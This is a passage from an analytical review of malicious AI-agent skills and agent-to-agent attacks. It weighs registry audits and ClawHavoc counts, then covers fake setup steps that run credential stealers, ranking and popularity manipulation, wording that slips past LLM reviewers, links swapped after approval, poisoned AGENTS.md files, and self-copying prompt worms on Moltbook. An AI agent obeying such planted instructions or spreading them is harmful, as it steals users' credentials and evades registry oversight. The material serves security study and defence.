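A larger problem is that precision depends on how common malicious skills are. Three false alarms among 150 harmless skills is a rate of 2%, which would produce almost 2,000 false alarms among the roughly 98,000 harmless skills in the full collection, compared with 157 real cases. The automatic steps produced fewer false alarms than that, but only 21% of the 762 skills they passed to the reviewers turned out to be malicious. The credibility of the 157 count therefore depends much more on the two reviewers, who agreed 94.5% of the time, than on the 99.6% figure.

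The registries have since removed all 157 skills, which Liu and colleagues treat as independent confirmation. The removals are fairly weak evidence, because an operator who receives a detailed malware report from security researchers has little reason to keep the skill online.

The count of 157 is also a minimum. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks their test had missed. At that rate, the unconfirmed candidates would add about 80 malicious skills and raise the malicious share to 0.24%. Another 4.9% of the sample were legitimate security tools, and the remaining 93.2% contained "dormant triggers", which had not activated within the test's 60 seconds. If all the skills with dormant triggers were malicious too, the share would be about 4%. That seems very unlikely, since a suspicious pattern that never ran is poor evidence of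 intent, but the true share could still be well above 0.16%. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

A single publisher accounts for 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). Each imitates a different brand, in fields from finance to healthcare. All 85 include the same 26 lines stating that the user's credentials are never transmitted, yet they install code from the attacker's server. They all come from skillsmp.com, which is why the malicious share there (0.19%) is more than twice that on skills.rest (0.08%). Without them, the share on skillsmp.com falls to 0.07%.

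### Flagged, critical and confirmed

An earlier study by Liu and colleagues found risky patterns in 26.1% of skills, more than 160 times the confirmed share. But it did not try to distinguish malice from carelessness or check whether suspicious code ever ran. A skill that reads a password from the computer's settings matches a pattern for credential theft, even if it only uses the password to log in somewhere. Liu and colleagues make the same objection to a Cisco scan that rated 10.7% of skills as critical.

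Snyk's audit has a similar spread within a single registry. Of the 3,984 skills, 1,467 (36.8%) had at least one flaw, 534 (13.4%) had at least one critical flaw, and reviewers confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious. The widest category includes much normal behaviour. For instance, 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub drew a warning for fetching third-party material, which exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection but is also what many people want a skill to do.

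The critical category is narrower, but it can also include harmless skills. It covers prompt injection (2.6% of ClawHub skills), malicious code (5.3%) and suspicious downloads (10.9%). About 434 of the 534 skills in the category have the download warning. A link to a program from an unfamiliar GitHub user can trigger that warning, whether the program is malware or a hobbyist's useful tool.

The count of 76 confirmed malicious skills is too low because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. They also counted copies republished under other names or accounts separately, so 76 is a minimum number of malicious listings, not of distinct attacks.

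The table in Snyk's (2026) announcement of the audit gives 2.6% for prompt injection on ClawHub and lists 1,467 skills with any flaw, including careless mistakes. The headline of the same announcement instead reports prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. The announcement also gives 10.9% for skills with a password or key written into them, whereas the technical report by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues gives 0.7%. The technical report is the better source for all of these figures.

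The reported share of skills confirmed as malicious is 12 times higher on ClawHub than on the two sites in Liu and colleagues' study (1.9% against 0.16%). The share flagged by automatic scanners is only 3 times higher (13.4% against 4.4%), and some of that gap must come from the use of different scanners. In Liu and colleagues' data, 27 times as many skills were flagged as were confirmed. The counts therefore differ more because of how studies define a malicious skill than because of which registry they examine.

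### ClawHavoc

Snyk took its copy of ClawHub in the middle of a large attack. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, which placed more than 300 malicious skills on one marketplace. Their instructions included a step, disguised as routine setup, in which the agent downloaded and ran a program. The program stole browser logins, stored passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which give access to other machines.

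The counts for this period grew quickly, and they don't all cover the same thing. The group OpenSourceMalware first documented a campaign of more than 30 skills. On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. Punto Informatico's *OpenClaw collabora con VirusTotal per la sicurezza* put the figure at over 400 when OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would check the skills on ClawHub.

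Three totals often appear next to the name ClawHavoc: 341, over 800 and 1,184. The security company Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills at the start of February, found 341 malicious ones and attributed nearly all of them to this campaign. Later that month, Koi raised its total to over 800, by which time ClawHub had grown to more than 10,000 skills. Antiy, another security company, counted 1,184, which appears to include skills that ClawHub had already taken down. The later totals are better read as counts of all the malicious skills found on ClawHub up to a given date than as the size of one campaign.

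Koi's 341 malicious skills are 11.9% of the 2,857 it examined. If all of them were also in Snyk's copy of the registry, they would make up 8.6% of it, more than four times the share that Snyk confirmed. Snyk's 534 critical flags could include all 341. The counts most likely differ because Snyk's reviewers did not review most of Koi's skills.

A few accounts produced many of these skills. One ClawHub account published more than 300 malicious skills, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. VirusTotal had by then analysed just over 3,000 OpenClaw skill packages, according to its *Code Insight + OpenClaw skill packages, Private Scanning + Livehunt Rules* (2026), so that account alone could have raised the malicious share to about 10%. Another account in Snyk's audit had more than 40 skills built on the same pattern. The real attacks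 in Guo and colleagues' collection were just as concentrated.

Bitdefender, another antivirus company, estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed on ClawHub in the first week of February were malicious. At that rate, about 680 of Snyk's 3,984 skills would be malicious, nine times as many as Snyk confirmed but only about a quarter more than it flagged as critical. The registry was also growing faster, from fewer than 50 new skills a day in mid-January to more than 500 a day by early February, according to Snyk. At the later pace, ClawHub gained a thousand skills in two days, and if one account uploaded 300 malicious skills among them, the malicious share would rise by several percentage points. Two companies that examined ClawHub a few days apart, with different rules, could easily arrive at 12% and 17%. Neither figure is a reliable guide to skills elsewhere or in other months.

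### Counts from later in 2026

The share of skills that ESET rated malicious fell as its sample grew. Between March and May, the number of skills it had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, and the number it rated malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000. The malicious share therefore fell from 1% to about 0.3%, and the suspicious share fell from roughly 17% to 3%. These declines don't show that skills became safer, because ESET may have started with the places where it expected trouble.

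ESET's 0.3% is probably the most useful figure so far for skills in general, because the sample is so large. It is also only about twice the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found in January with a different method. Later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in their first collection, which would be about 1.2 million, so ESET's sample may cover a large part of what was public at the time.

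VirusTotal's 18.5% from October is a share of the 35,878 skills submitted to it. People tend to submit files they already distrust, but ClawHub also has its skills checked there routinely. This mixture doesn't represent any registry, so the percentage can't be used to estimate how many shared skills are malicious.

VirusTotal also counts some skills that wouldn't have hurt anyone. It singled out 90 of the 6,637 for hiding their instructions from human readers: 56 behind long runs of blank lines, 28 in comments that a web page doesn't display, and 6 in invisible characters. Some of the last six are demonstrations. One opens the computer's calculator, a traditional way to prove that an attack works, and another contains a placeholder where the harmful command would go. There is a case for including them, because users could install them and an attacker could adapt them. But they might not have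 counted as malicious under Liu and colleagues' rules, which require intentional abuse.

Counts based on submissions can also miss attacks. In November the security company AIR Security reported on TrojanPony, a campaign that offered "improved" versions of popular Claude Code skills and installed a password stealer on Windows computers. According to IT之家's *专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*, nobody had submitted the malicious files from one of these skills to VirusTotal, although skills.sh still listed the skill on 26 November. Copies can also inflate a total. AIR Security counted 487 affected code repositories, but 413 were forks, meaning copies of the malicious skills that remained on GitHub under other accounts. Another 51 involved a fake version of a video game.

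A count without a sample size is weak evidence of how common malicious skills are. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that the security company Acronis identified more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills. This shows that attackers were still using OpenClaw skills to deliver malware, but the total could be 10% of the skills Acronis looked at or 0.1%.

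### Code, instructions or both?

Findings about what malicious skills contain also differ. All 76 of Snyk's confirmed cases had malicious code, and 91% also had prompt injection. Liu and colleagues describe two strategies. "Data thieves" run a remote script, which 118 of the 157 skills do, and "agent hijackers" override the agent's instructions, which 24 do. Only 8 do both. VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of its malicious skills.

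Much of the difference depends on how each group would label the same skill. For example, a skill may have one of the false prerequisites described earlier, where the required download is the malware. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues define prompt injection as hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose, so they could count this skill as both injection and malicious code. Liu and colleagues would record a remote script but not an override, because the skill doesn't tell the agent to ignore any rule.

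The two strategies Liu and colleagues describe are also less distinct in their own data than the division suggests. They labelled 632 harmful elements in the 157 skills, and 84.2% of these were in SKILL.md files, against 8.5% in scripts. So even the skills that steal data rely heavily on commands written into the instructions. Separately from overrides, Liu and colleagues counted 119 instances of wording that steers the agent, for example by getting it to suppress warnings. In 82 of the 157 skills (52%), code execution appears together with steering, an override or an abuse of permissions. That share is much closer to Snyk's 91% than 8 out of 157 (5%) is.

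The large publisher with 85 skills affects this result too. If remote scripts and overrides were independent of each other, the expected number of skills with both would be

118 × 24 / 157 ≈ 18

and 8 is clearly fewer. But at least 83 of that publisher's skills run a remote script, and probably none of them contains an override, since they share a template and only 24 skills in the whole set have one. Among the other 72 skills, about 35 run a remote script, and the expected number with both becomes

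35 × 24 / 72 ≈ 12

Finding 8 instead of 12 is thin evidence for two separate kinds of attacker.

Ox Security, another vendor, says its results suggest that attackers no longer need malicious code. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including packages, MCP servers and skills. Among the skills it flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile text in a tool's description), and 44% told agents to send data out. None of the flagged skills ran code when installed or imported.

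That zero doesn't rule out malicious code, because a skill's scripts normally run only when the agent calls them during a task, so a skill could contain ransomware and still not be counted. The percentages also refer to skills that Ox flagged, which are not necessarily all malicious, and 26% is well short of a majority. Ox's figures show that many suspicious skills try to direct the agent through wording, but not that malicious code has become rare.

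VirusTotal's 62% is better evidence for attacks by wording alone, because it is a share of the 6,637 skills that VirusTotal judged malicious. The contrast with Snyk's audit could mean that attackers changed their methods between February and October, or that scanners got better at recognising harmful prose. When ClawHub started using VirusTotal in February, OpenClaw's developer warned that the check would not stop a skill whose attack was written in natural language, according to Punto Informatico. Snyk's reviewers only examined skills that a scanner had already flagged, so an attack that the scanner missed could not be among the 76. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the published counts aren't enough to separate their effects.

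### Listed skills and installed skills

Snyk told its readers that if they had installed a skill in the past month, there was a 13% chance that it contained a critical flaw. This would be right if people picked skills from ClawHub at random, but some skills have far more users than others, and Snyk's scanner found no critical flaws in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh.

Choosing popular skills is still a poor safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with substantial download counts, and they warn that attackers can inflate these numbers. The security company Zenity found a family of cloned skills with 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Even if many of those downloads were fake, one such family could do more damage than hundreds of malicious skills that nobody installs. To estimate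 a user's risk, researchers would have to weight each malicious skill by its number of real installations, and none of the counts in the table is weighted this way.

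## How do malicious skills reach agents and stay installed?

Before Marta's agent could upload her invoices, "invoice-formatter" had to appear in her search results, look better than the other invoice skills and pass whatever check the registry made. Its author could still change it after she installed it, and her copy would stay on her laptop even if the registry deleted the original.

### Being found

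Many registries rank skills by meaning as well as by keyword. They use an embedding model to turn the user's query and each skill's text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. The skills whose lists are closest to the query's appear at the top. Skill authors write this text themselves, so they can word it to try to rank higher.

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) measured how much a skill's author can gain this way. They added about 20 tokens, roughly 1% of the average file's length, to the end of the SKILL.md files of the 20 top-listed ClawHub skills in each of five categories, such as email, travel and tax. A small language model proposed the additions piece by piece, and a program kept those that brought the file closest to a target query such as "travel". For one travel skill, the added text was a meaningless string of words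 about travel, languages and games.

With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the altered file scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. A higher score helps the attacker only if it moves the skill up the list, so Saha and colleagues also ranked each altered skill against the 20 skills in its category. The first row of the table gives the result expected by chance if the altered skill is one of 21 candidates.

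| Added text | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 14% | 24% | 48% |
| Tuned on the model that does the ranking | 56% | 65% | 80% |
| Tuned on another model, using its scores only | 14–18% | 24–27% | 50% |
| Tuned on another model, using its internals | 23–24% | 24–28% | 60–62% |

An attacker who can tune a skill's text on the registry's own embedding model is about four times as likely as chance to get the skill into the top three. Text tuned on a different model's scores raised the skill's own score in about 80% of cases but hardly moved the skill up the list. The attack therefore depends on knowing or guessing which model the registry uses.

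ClawHub also takes popularity into account. Saha and colleagues approximated its ranking as

score = word match + similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Altered skills given 579 downloads, the average on ClawHub, still won 74% of comparisons. In a harder test with the 50 newest skills on the site, the altered versions had no downloads. They won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the originals had collected downloads in the meantime. The score rises with the logarithm of downloads, so a skill's first ten downloads add as much as going from 579 to about 6,400. An attacker with a new skill therefore gains a lot from a small number of fake downloads.

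### False popularity

In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. ClawHub counted repeat downloads by the same person, so he used a short script to push the skill's download count past 4,000. The Stack reports that this took the skill to the top of the download chart, and that developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the skill only displayed a message saying that it had hacked the user "harmlessly".

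Chang, Narajala and Habler, who work for the network company Cisco, ran the same skill in OpenClaw and called it "functionally malware". Cisco's scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical: a command that silently sent data to the author's server, and an injection that made the agent run this command without asking. These findings may well be accurate, since O'Reilly presumably needed some signal from the machines to know which countries they were in. But Chang and colleagues use the skill as an example of what malicious actors do, although it was a researcher who had inflated the count, to show that it was possible.

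After O'Reilly's script, Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* described a ClawHub flaw that let attackers forge download counts. Anyone could raise a skill's count without logging in, according to VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill*. Agents that pick skills by popularity are as exposed to forged counts as people are.

### Being chosen

When an agent chooses between skills, it relies heavily on their descriptions. Saha and colleagues tested this by making four copies of each of their 100 skills, changing only the description by adding one sentence. The added sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, told the agent to prefer it, claimed that it was actively maintained, or claimed that it was trustworthy. An agent then chose between the original and one copy for a task that suited both. Five tasks per copy gave 2,000 choices for each of four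 models, including GPT-5.

On average the models picked the copy 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Exaggerated claims and direct instructions worked best. Any author can add such a sentence with little effort, and the agent has no easy way to check it, though preferring the better-described of two otherwise identical skills isn't obviously a mistake. The effect may be smaller in a real list, where skills differ in what they do and several authors may exaggerate at once.

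Familiar names also influence what people install. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill named "clawhub", which posed as the registry's own command-line tool. VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* reports that the company Manifold Security found add-ons on ClawHub whose names made them look official.

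*Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, from ramimac.me, points out that skill names don't belong to any publisher and that anyone can call a skill "verified" or "official". Each registry decides whether to police such claims. ClawKit's directory page *What Would Elon Do?* lists O'Reilly's demonstration as "Official Verified", above a text in which he warns readers not to trust popularity figures.

### Being approved

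Wording also affects whether a skill passes a registry's checks. Saha and colleagues built a local imitation of ClawHub's checks, with fixed search rules, a language model that reviews the text, and a VirusTotal scan. They inserted harmful instructions in plain words into 47 skills that had passed all three, producing 94 malicious versions. The checks flagged every version, but rated only 68.2% as malicious and the rest as suspicious. A registry that blocks only skills rated malicious and puts a warning on suspicious ones would have left about 32% of the malicious versions available.

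They then tried four ways of disguising the instructions. Asking the reviewing model for a favourable verdict barely helped, and 36.5% of the versions were not blocked. That share was 66.3% when the harmful act was part of a checklist for completing the task, and 73.9% when it was described as routine automation. The most effective disguise was to place the harmful instruction further down a long file, because the reviewing model received only the beginning. The checks blocked none of these versions and rated 87.1% as clean.

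A registry can fix that last weakness by having the model review the whole file. The checklist and the routine wording are harder to fix because the reviewer has to infer intent from ordinary prose. However, Saha and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it wasn't blocked, whether or not an agent would later have obeyed the instruction. ClawHub's real checks may also behave differently from the imitation, although the team compared the imitation's verdicts with ClawHub's own reports. ClawHub does leave some skills available with a warning. According to OpenClaw, it shows findings from SkillSpector, a scanner by the chip maker Nvidia, as advisories that don't automatically block a skill.

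### Clones that turned malicious

Even a correct review applies only to the text the reviewer saw, and an attacker can change a skill's text before an agent reads it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. With skills, the gap between review and use can last for months, and an attacker can use that time to collect installs and a good reputation before changing the text.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces one such attack on skills.sh in July 2026, which used cloned skills that reached 1.7 million downloads. On 2 July the attacker copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name to the original's. The copy included Paperclip's skills, which appeared on skills.sh on 5 July. They were still harmless, but one already showed 2,264 installs. That's a lot for a three-day-old copy, so the counter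 may have been inflated from the start.

On 11 July the attacker added a new setup guide in seven places in the project. It contained instructions for agents to download and run a program that searched more than a hundred locations on the machine for passwords and keys and sent what it found to the attacker. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. An agent opened the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and the guide presented the attacker's version as the only supported one. ClawHavoc used false setup steps in a similar way, but here the attacker added the step after the skills had attracted users.

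The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI. Other researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after they turned malicious and appeared on its list of trending skills.

The 1.7 million downloads are the sum of the install counters for the whole family on 2 August. Zenity Labs stresses that these are not unique users and that the number of victims is unknown. Several skills showed counts near 300,000, and about six such counts would make up the total, so much of it may come from the same installations counted once for each skill. Even 300,000 could include repeat and automated installs, as well as agents that never had a reason to open the setup guide.

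Some of this account has outside support. The people who caught the PyPI packages independently reported them as malware, and the install counts came from skills.sh. Zenity Labs says that Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and code within 12 hours of its report. The reconstruction of the campaign and the test runs, in which the program collected live credentials, are Zenity Labs' own work. TechRadar reports that Zenity Labs also found hundreds of reserved names, apparently kept for future attacks. The skills under those names were empty, so a scanner could find nothing wrong with them.

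### A clean skill with a changeable link

In the Paperclip campaign the skill's files changed, so a second scan could have caught the attack. In June 2026 the security company AIR described a demonstration in which the files never had to change. Its skill, "brand-landingpage", was presented as a way to design a web page with Stitch, a Google tool. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) quotes the setup steps, which are instructions for the agent to treat Stitch's online documentation as the authority, install the software if it is missing, and avoid bothering the user with technical details. Hoppe observes that an honest author could write the same steps for any new tool.

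Only the web address in the skill was wrong: it belonged to AIR and at first led to the genuine documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

To make the skill look trustworthy, AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the skill was added after a few days, so it appeared to have about 36,000 stars, which people had given to other work. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

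AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and every scanner it tried rated the skill as safe. It counted the agents by the email addresses they sent back. Nobody else has confirmed the number, and The Hacker News notes that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace, which gave it a commercial reason to publicise the result. But the attack method is sound, because the scanners examine only the files submitted to them, and others had independently demonstrated this weakness.

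Hoppe confirmed how the skill entered the collection by tracing its submission and review on GitHub. The file was still there on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. If AIR gives up the address, its next owner could write new instructions for every agent that still has the skill.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills (about 116) fetch code or instructions from outside at run time, as do 21% (about 16) of the skills they confirmed as malicious. Roughly one in seven skills with this feature was confirmed malicious, compared with about one in fifty across the whole registry. The feature is a useful warning sign, but banning it would probably also remove many harmless skills.

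### Moltbook's self-updating skill

Moltbook's own skill fetches outside instructions by design. Agents that install it run a regular routine called a heartbeat. Goldberg, in *The Mechanics Behind MoltBook*, quotes the rule: if at least four hours have passed since the last visit, the agent fetches the heartbeat file from the site and follows it. (Schlicht's figure of about 30 minutes suggests that the interval has changed or that it varies between agents.)

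The heartbeat file that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reproduce starts with a check for updates. The agent compares the version number on the site with its saved one. If the site has a new version, the agent downloads the current SKILL.md and heartbeat files and overwrites its own copies.

This design gives agents the new instructions they need when the site adds a feature, much as updates do for a browser. But browsers normally check that an update carries its maker's digital signature, whereas these steps have the agent save whatever the site returns. Anyone who controls the site, including an intruder, can therefore give new instructions to every agent that follows the routine, and nobody reviews the text before the agents save it.

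Beurer-Kellner and colleagues put the number of users exposed in this way at 1.5 million. The number of active agents is probably much smaller, because few of Moltbook's registered agents have a verified owner. The researchers describe a weakness in the design and don't report that anyone has exploited it.

### Instructions that arrive with a project

An agent can also get instructions from a project's own files, without any registry. Many software projects include an AGENTS.md file with instructions for coding agents on how to build and test the project and which conventions to follow. Codex and several other agents read it when they start work in the project's folder. Claude Code uses a similar file, CLAUDE.md, and Cursor has its own rule files.

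Suppose a programmer downloads a stranger's project to investigate a bug and asks an agent to run the tests. The agent first reads the project's AGENTS.md file. If the file says the agent must first download a "test helper", the agent may download and run it, although the programmer never decided to install anything. No registry has ranked or scanned AGENTS.md. Anyone whose contribution the project accepts can edit the file, and each project update can bring a new version among dozens of code changes.

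A project can carry skills in the same way. In the Paperclip clone, one of the seven copies of the malicious setup guide was in the folder where Claude Code looks for a project's own skills. A programmer who downloaded the clone from GitHub would have received that copy without visiting skills.sh.

Goldberg, whose company Knostic sells a tool that scans rule files for hidden instructions, warns that attackers can modify or replace these files. He adds that organisations shouldn't depend on such rules for security, because agents don't follow them reliably. This unreliability matters less to an attacker, who may need only one agent to obey once. The counts of malicious skills in registries don't include rule files, so they don't show how often attackers use this route.

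### After removal

When a registry removes a skill, installed copies remain on users' machines. Zenity Labs warned that users of the Paperclip clones had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar. If the malicious program had already run, deleting the skill was not enough, because the attacker might have the user's keys. In that case, Zenity Labs advises treating the agent and its machine as compromised. A malicious skill could also copy its instructions into AGENTS.md or another file that the agent reads at startup, where they would remain after the skill is deleted.

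Attackers can also publish the same skill again. ClawHub removed the fake "clawhub" tool on 3 February, but Snyk found a variant called "clawdhub1" that was still active and had nearly 100 installs. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their audit on 5 February, 8 of the 76 skills they had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub.

A registry can't remove copies of a skill from other sites. O'Reilly's demonstration skill, for example, is also in a GitHub collection, and OpenSkillIndex's *What Would Elon Do?* gives a command for installing it from there. Registries could share hashes (short fingerprints calculated from a skill's files) to try to block known malicious skills, but a hash from one marketplace may not match the copy on another. Salát's *Fingerprinting AI Agent Skills* reports that the same skill can have different hashes on different marketplaces.

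## What happens when agents read each other's posts, and can harmful instructions spread?

A malicious post can affect an agent that simply reads it, while a malicious skill has to be installed first. If an OpenClaw agent follows the instructions in a malicious post during one of its regular visits to Moltbook and reposts the text, the next agents to visit will read the copy.

### What the posts ask agents to do

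In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) examined 228,684 posts written by about 39,500 accounts during Moltbook's first seventeen days, 28 January to 13 February 2026. A language model classified the posts, and specialists reviewed about 400 of its classifications.

| Class | What it covers | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary discussion | 186,891 | 81.72% |
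| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | Flattery, appeals to fear, anti-human rhetoric, demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of credentials, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but not sorted further | | 513 | 0.22% |

The harmful classes add up to 18.28% of the posts, the figure 10a Labs puts first in its findings. This is a poor measure of how often an agent on Moltbook encounters an attack, because seven in ten of the harmful posts are in the manipulative class. Reviewers disagreed with the model most often on this class, and 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad. A post arguing that machines should stop serving people could be classified as manipulative even if it doesn't ask its readers to do anything.

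The 1.48% figure is better because a security expert also checked the posts that the model had flagged as malicious, but not all of these posts are attacks on agents. The two largest groups in this class are a trading scam (about 200 posts) and predictions that civilisation will collapse (about 180). Two accounts wrote all the posts in each group.

The posts that do target agents fall into several types. Some contain fake system text with orders to upvote or follow an account. Others offer a new skill or configuration file for the agent to save where it will load again later. One post advertises free access to Claude Opus 4.5 through a stranger's server, which would let the server's owner read every prompt and alter every answer. Others present a single command as a quick way to join a project, but the command would run code from an unknown address on the agent's machine. A few are plain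 requests for other agents' secret keys.

A few people can produce a lot of this material. On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to the same operator published 7,179 posts in two spam campaigns. The first campaign repeated a slogan about agents uniting against humans, and 4,999 copies of it appeared within one minute. The second greeted other agents and added what looked like hidden system text, with fake calls for upvotes and follows. If the model classed all these posts as harmful, which their content makes likely, the two accounts wrote about 17% of the study's harmful posts that day.

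10a Labs measured what agents could have read on Moltbook and did not try to measure whether any were compromised. Its data don't show which agents read a given post, whether any of them ran the commands, or whether anyone lost a key.

### How other agents respond

Some agents answer these posts with warnings. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, tried to measure how common this is, using 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from a public archive of the site. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained at least one term from a list that included "run", "should" and "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. The similarity to the 18.28% from 10a Labs is a coincidence, since the list would match harmless instructions such as recipes but not insults.

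They then searched the comments for terms such as "unsafe" and "risky". These terms appeared in a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than of replies to other posts. Most replies to both kinds of post were neutral, and overall agents endorsed posts more often than they cautioned against them.

Manik and Wang see this as an early form of social regulation among agents. They may be right, but the subject of the posts could also explain it. Posts that tell agents to run something are probably more likely to be about security, and replies about security tend to contain words like "risky" even when they don't warn anyone. Many replies were probably also missing from the archive, which held only about one comment for every seven posts at the time. A larger copy used in a later study had two and a half comments per post.

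The later study, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments for patterns typical of attacks and found 15,915 matches. Of these, 61.5% were what the researchers call API injection, 31.9% were social engineering (persuasion or deception) and 3.7% were prompt injection. These percentages measure how often each kind of attack appeared, not how often it succeeded, so they don't support the researchers' claim that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection.

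They also found that attack posts had an average score of 309, six times the average for other posts, and concluded that the site's ranking rewards attacks. A few posts with extreme scores produce much of this gap. Even if all 15,915 matches were separate posts, their scores would total about 4.9 million, and four posts account for 2.8 million of that. The top post, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, or 27 for every agent in the data. Another post from the same period described a flaw in the voting system and included code for casting 50 votes at once. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what agents wanted to read.

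About 7.5% of the replies to attack posts were warnings or reports, 4.9% were compliant, and 17.0% treated the attack as an interesting philosophical idea. A compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent obeyed, because a model can write that it has done something without doing it. An agent might also have obeyed without replying.

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes one attack in more detail. As bait, an account posted that its human abused it and that it was publishing his cryptocurrency key in revenge. The account's other posts contained instructions, marked as critical, for building a skill that would transfer cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. Some agents joined the discussion, while others explained the attack in the comments and told the rest not to process the text. Zenity Labs has not verified that any agent sent money.

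In another case, a post does seem to have influenced agents' behavior, although the stakes were low. Its text described the post as already popular, and agents upvoted it. Several then explained in the comments why the trick had worked.

### Who is writing?

People may have written many of these posts and some of the replies. Moltbook checks who posts in two ways. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), it links accounts to a verified login on the social network X, which at best connects an agent to a person. It also uses the puzzle introduced in February, but 10a Labs notes that a person who gets past it can then post automatically. The two spam campaigns took place before the puzzle existed, and an exposed database had meanwhile allowed outsiders to take over other people's agents.

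Ning Li estimated, in an analysis cited by 10a Labs, that humans may influence most active accounts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that activity rose and fell with business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that many owners direct their agents in real time. They also found signs of coordination, such as numbered names and duplicate posts, in 3,734 accounts (13.7%). The largest operation used 136 names to post the same text 2,411 times as part of a scheme for creating cryptocurrency tokens. Manik and Wang's assumption that their archive contains no human writing now looks untenable.

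10a Labs replies that an attack is equally dangerous whether an agent or a person wrote it. This is a good answer about exposure, because the agent that reads the post has the same tools and access to its owner's files either way. But it doesn't support the claim that agents regulate one another, since a person may have typed the warnings. It also doesn't show that instructions spread. When a hundred accounts repeat a post, the agents behind them may have read it and obeyed, or one operator may control all the accounts.

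### What a self-copying instruction needs

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a real Moltbook post that asked agents to write about daily life with their humans in a forum called m/askmoltys. The post also asked them to paste the entire invitation at the end of all their future posts and to save this rule in their memory. The request was harmless, but it had the structure of a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

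For the invitation to spread, an agent has to read it among the site's other posts, obey it, and store the rule in a file, because the agent's next visit will usually start with an empty context. On that visit, the rule has to be back in the context and lead the agent to publish a copy complete enough for the next reader to go through the same steps.

Whether the text spreads further or dies out depends on the average number of new carriers that each carrier produces:

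R = readers × chance of obeying × chance of passing on

A small change in how readily agents obey can determine whether a harmful instruction dies out or spreads widely. Suppose 50 agents read each carrier's posts, 3% of them obey, and half of those publish copies. Each carrier then produces an average of R = 50 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.75 new carriers, and a single first carrier leads to about four in total, itself included. If 5% obey instead, R = 50 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the number of carriers tends to grow until most of the agents that could be persuaded have already read the text.

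A text with an R above 1 can still die out by chance. If it starts from a single carrier, with 50 readers who decide independently, a text with an R of 1.25 dies out about 62% of the time. A few failed attempts would therefore be weak evidence that spread is impossible.

The number of readers must include everyone who reads the carrier's copies for as long as it keeps posting them. An agent that forgets the rule after one session may reach 50 readers, while one that keeps it for a month could reach thousands. Storage is therefore important, even though it isn't a separate factor in the formula.

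### Worms in the laboratory

Greshake and colleagues described an email worm of this kind as a possibility in 2023. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated one called Morris II, which used self-copying prompts in email assistants, and Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* sent a malicious prompt through a group of connected agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that early attacks of this type relied on a shared memory that stored incoming text word for word, so the surrounding software copied the text and no agent had to be persuaded to do it.

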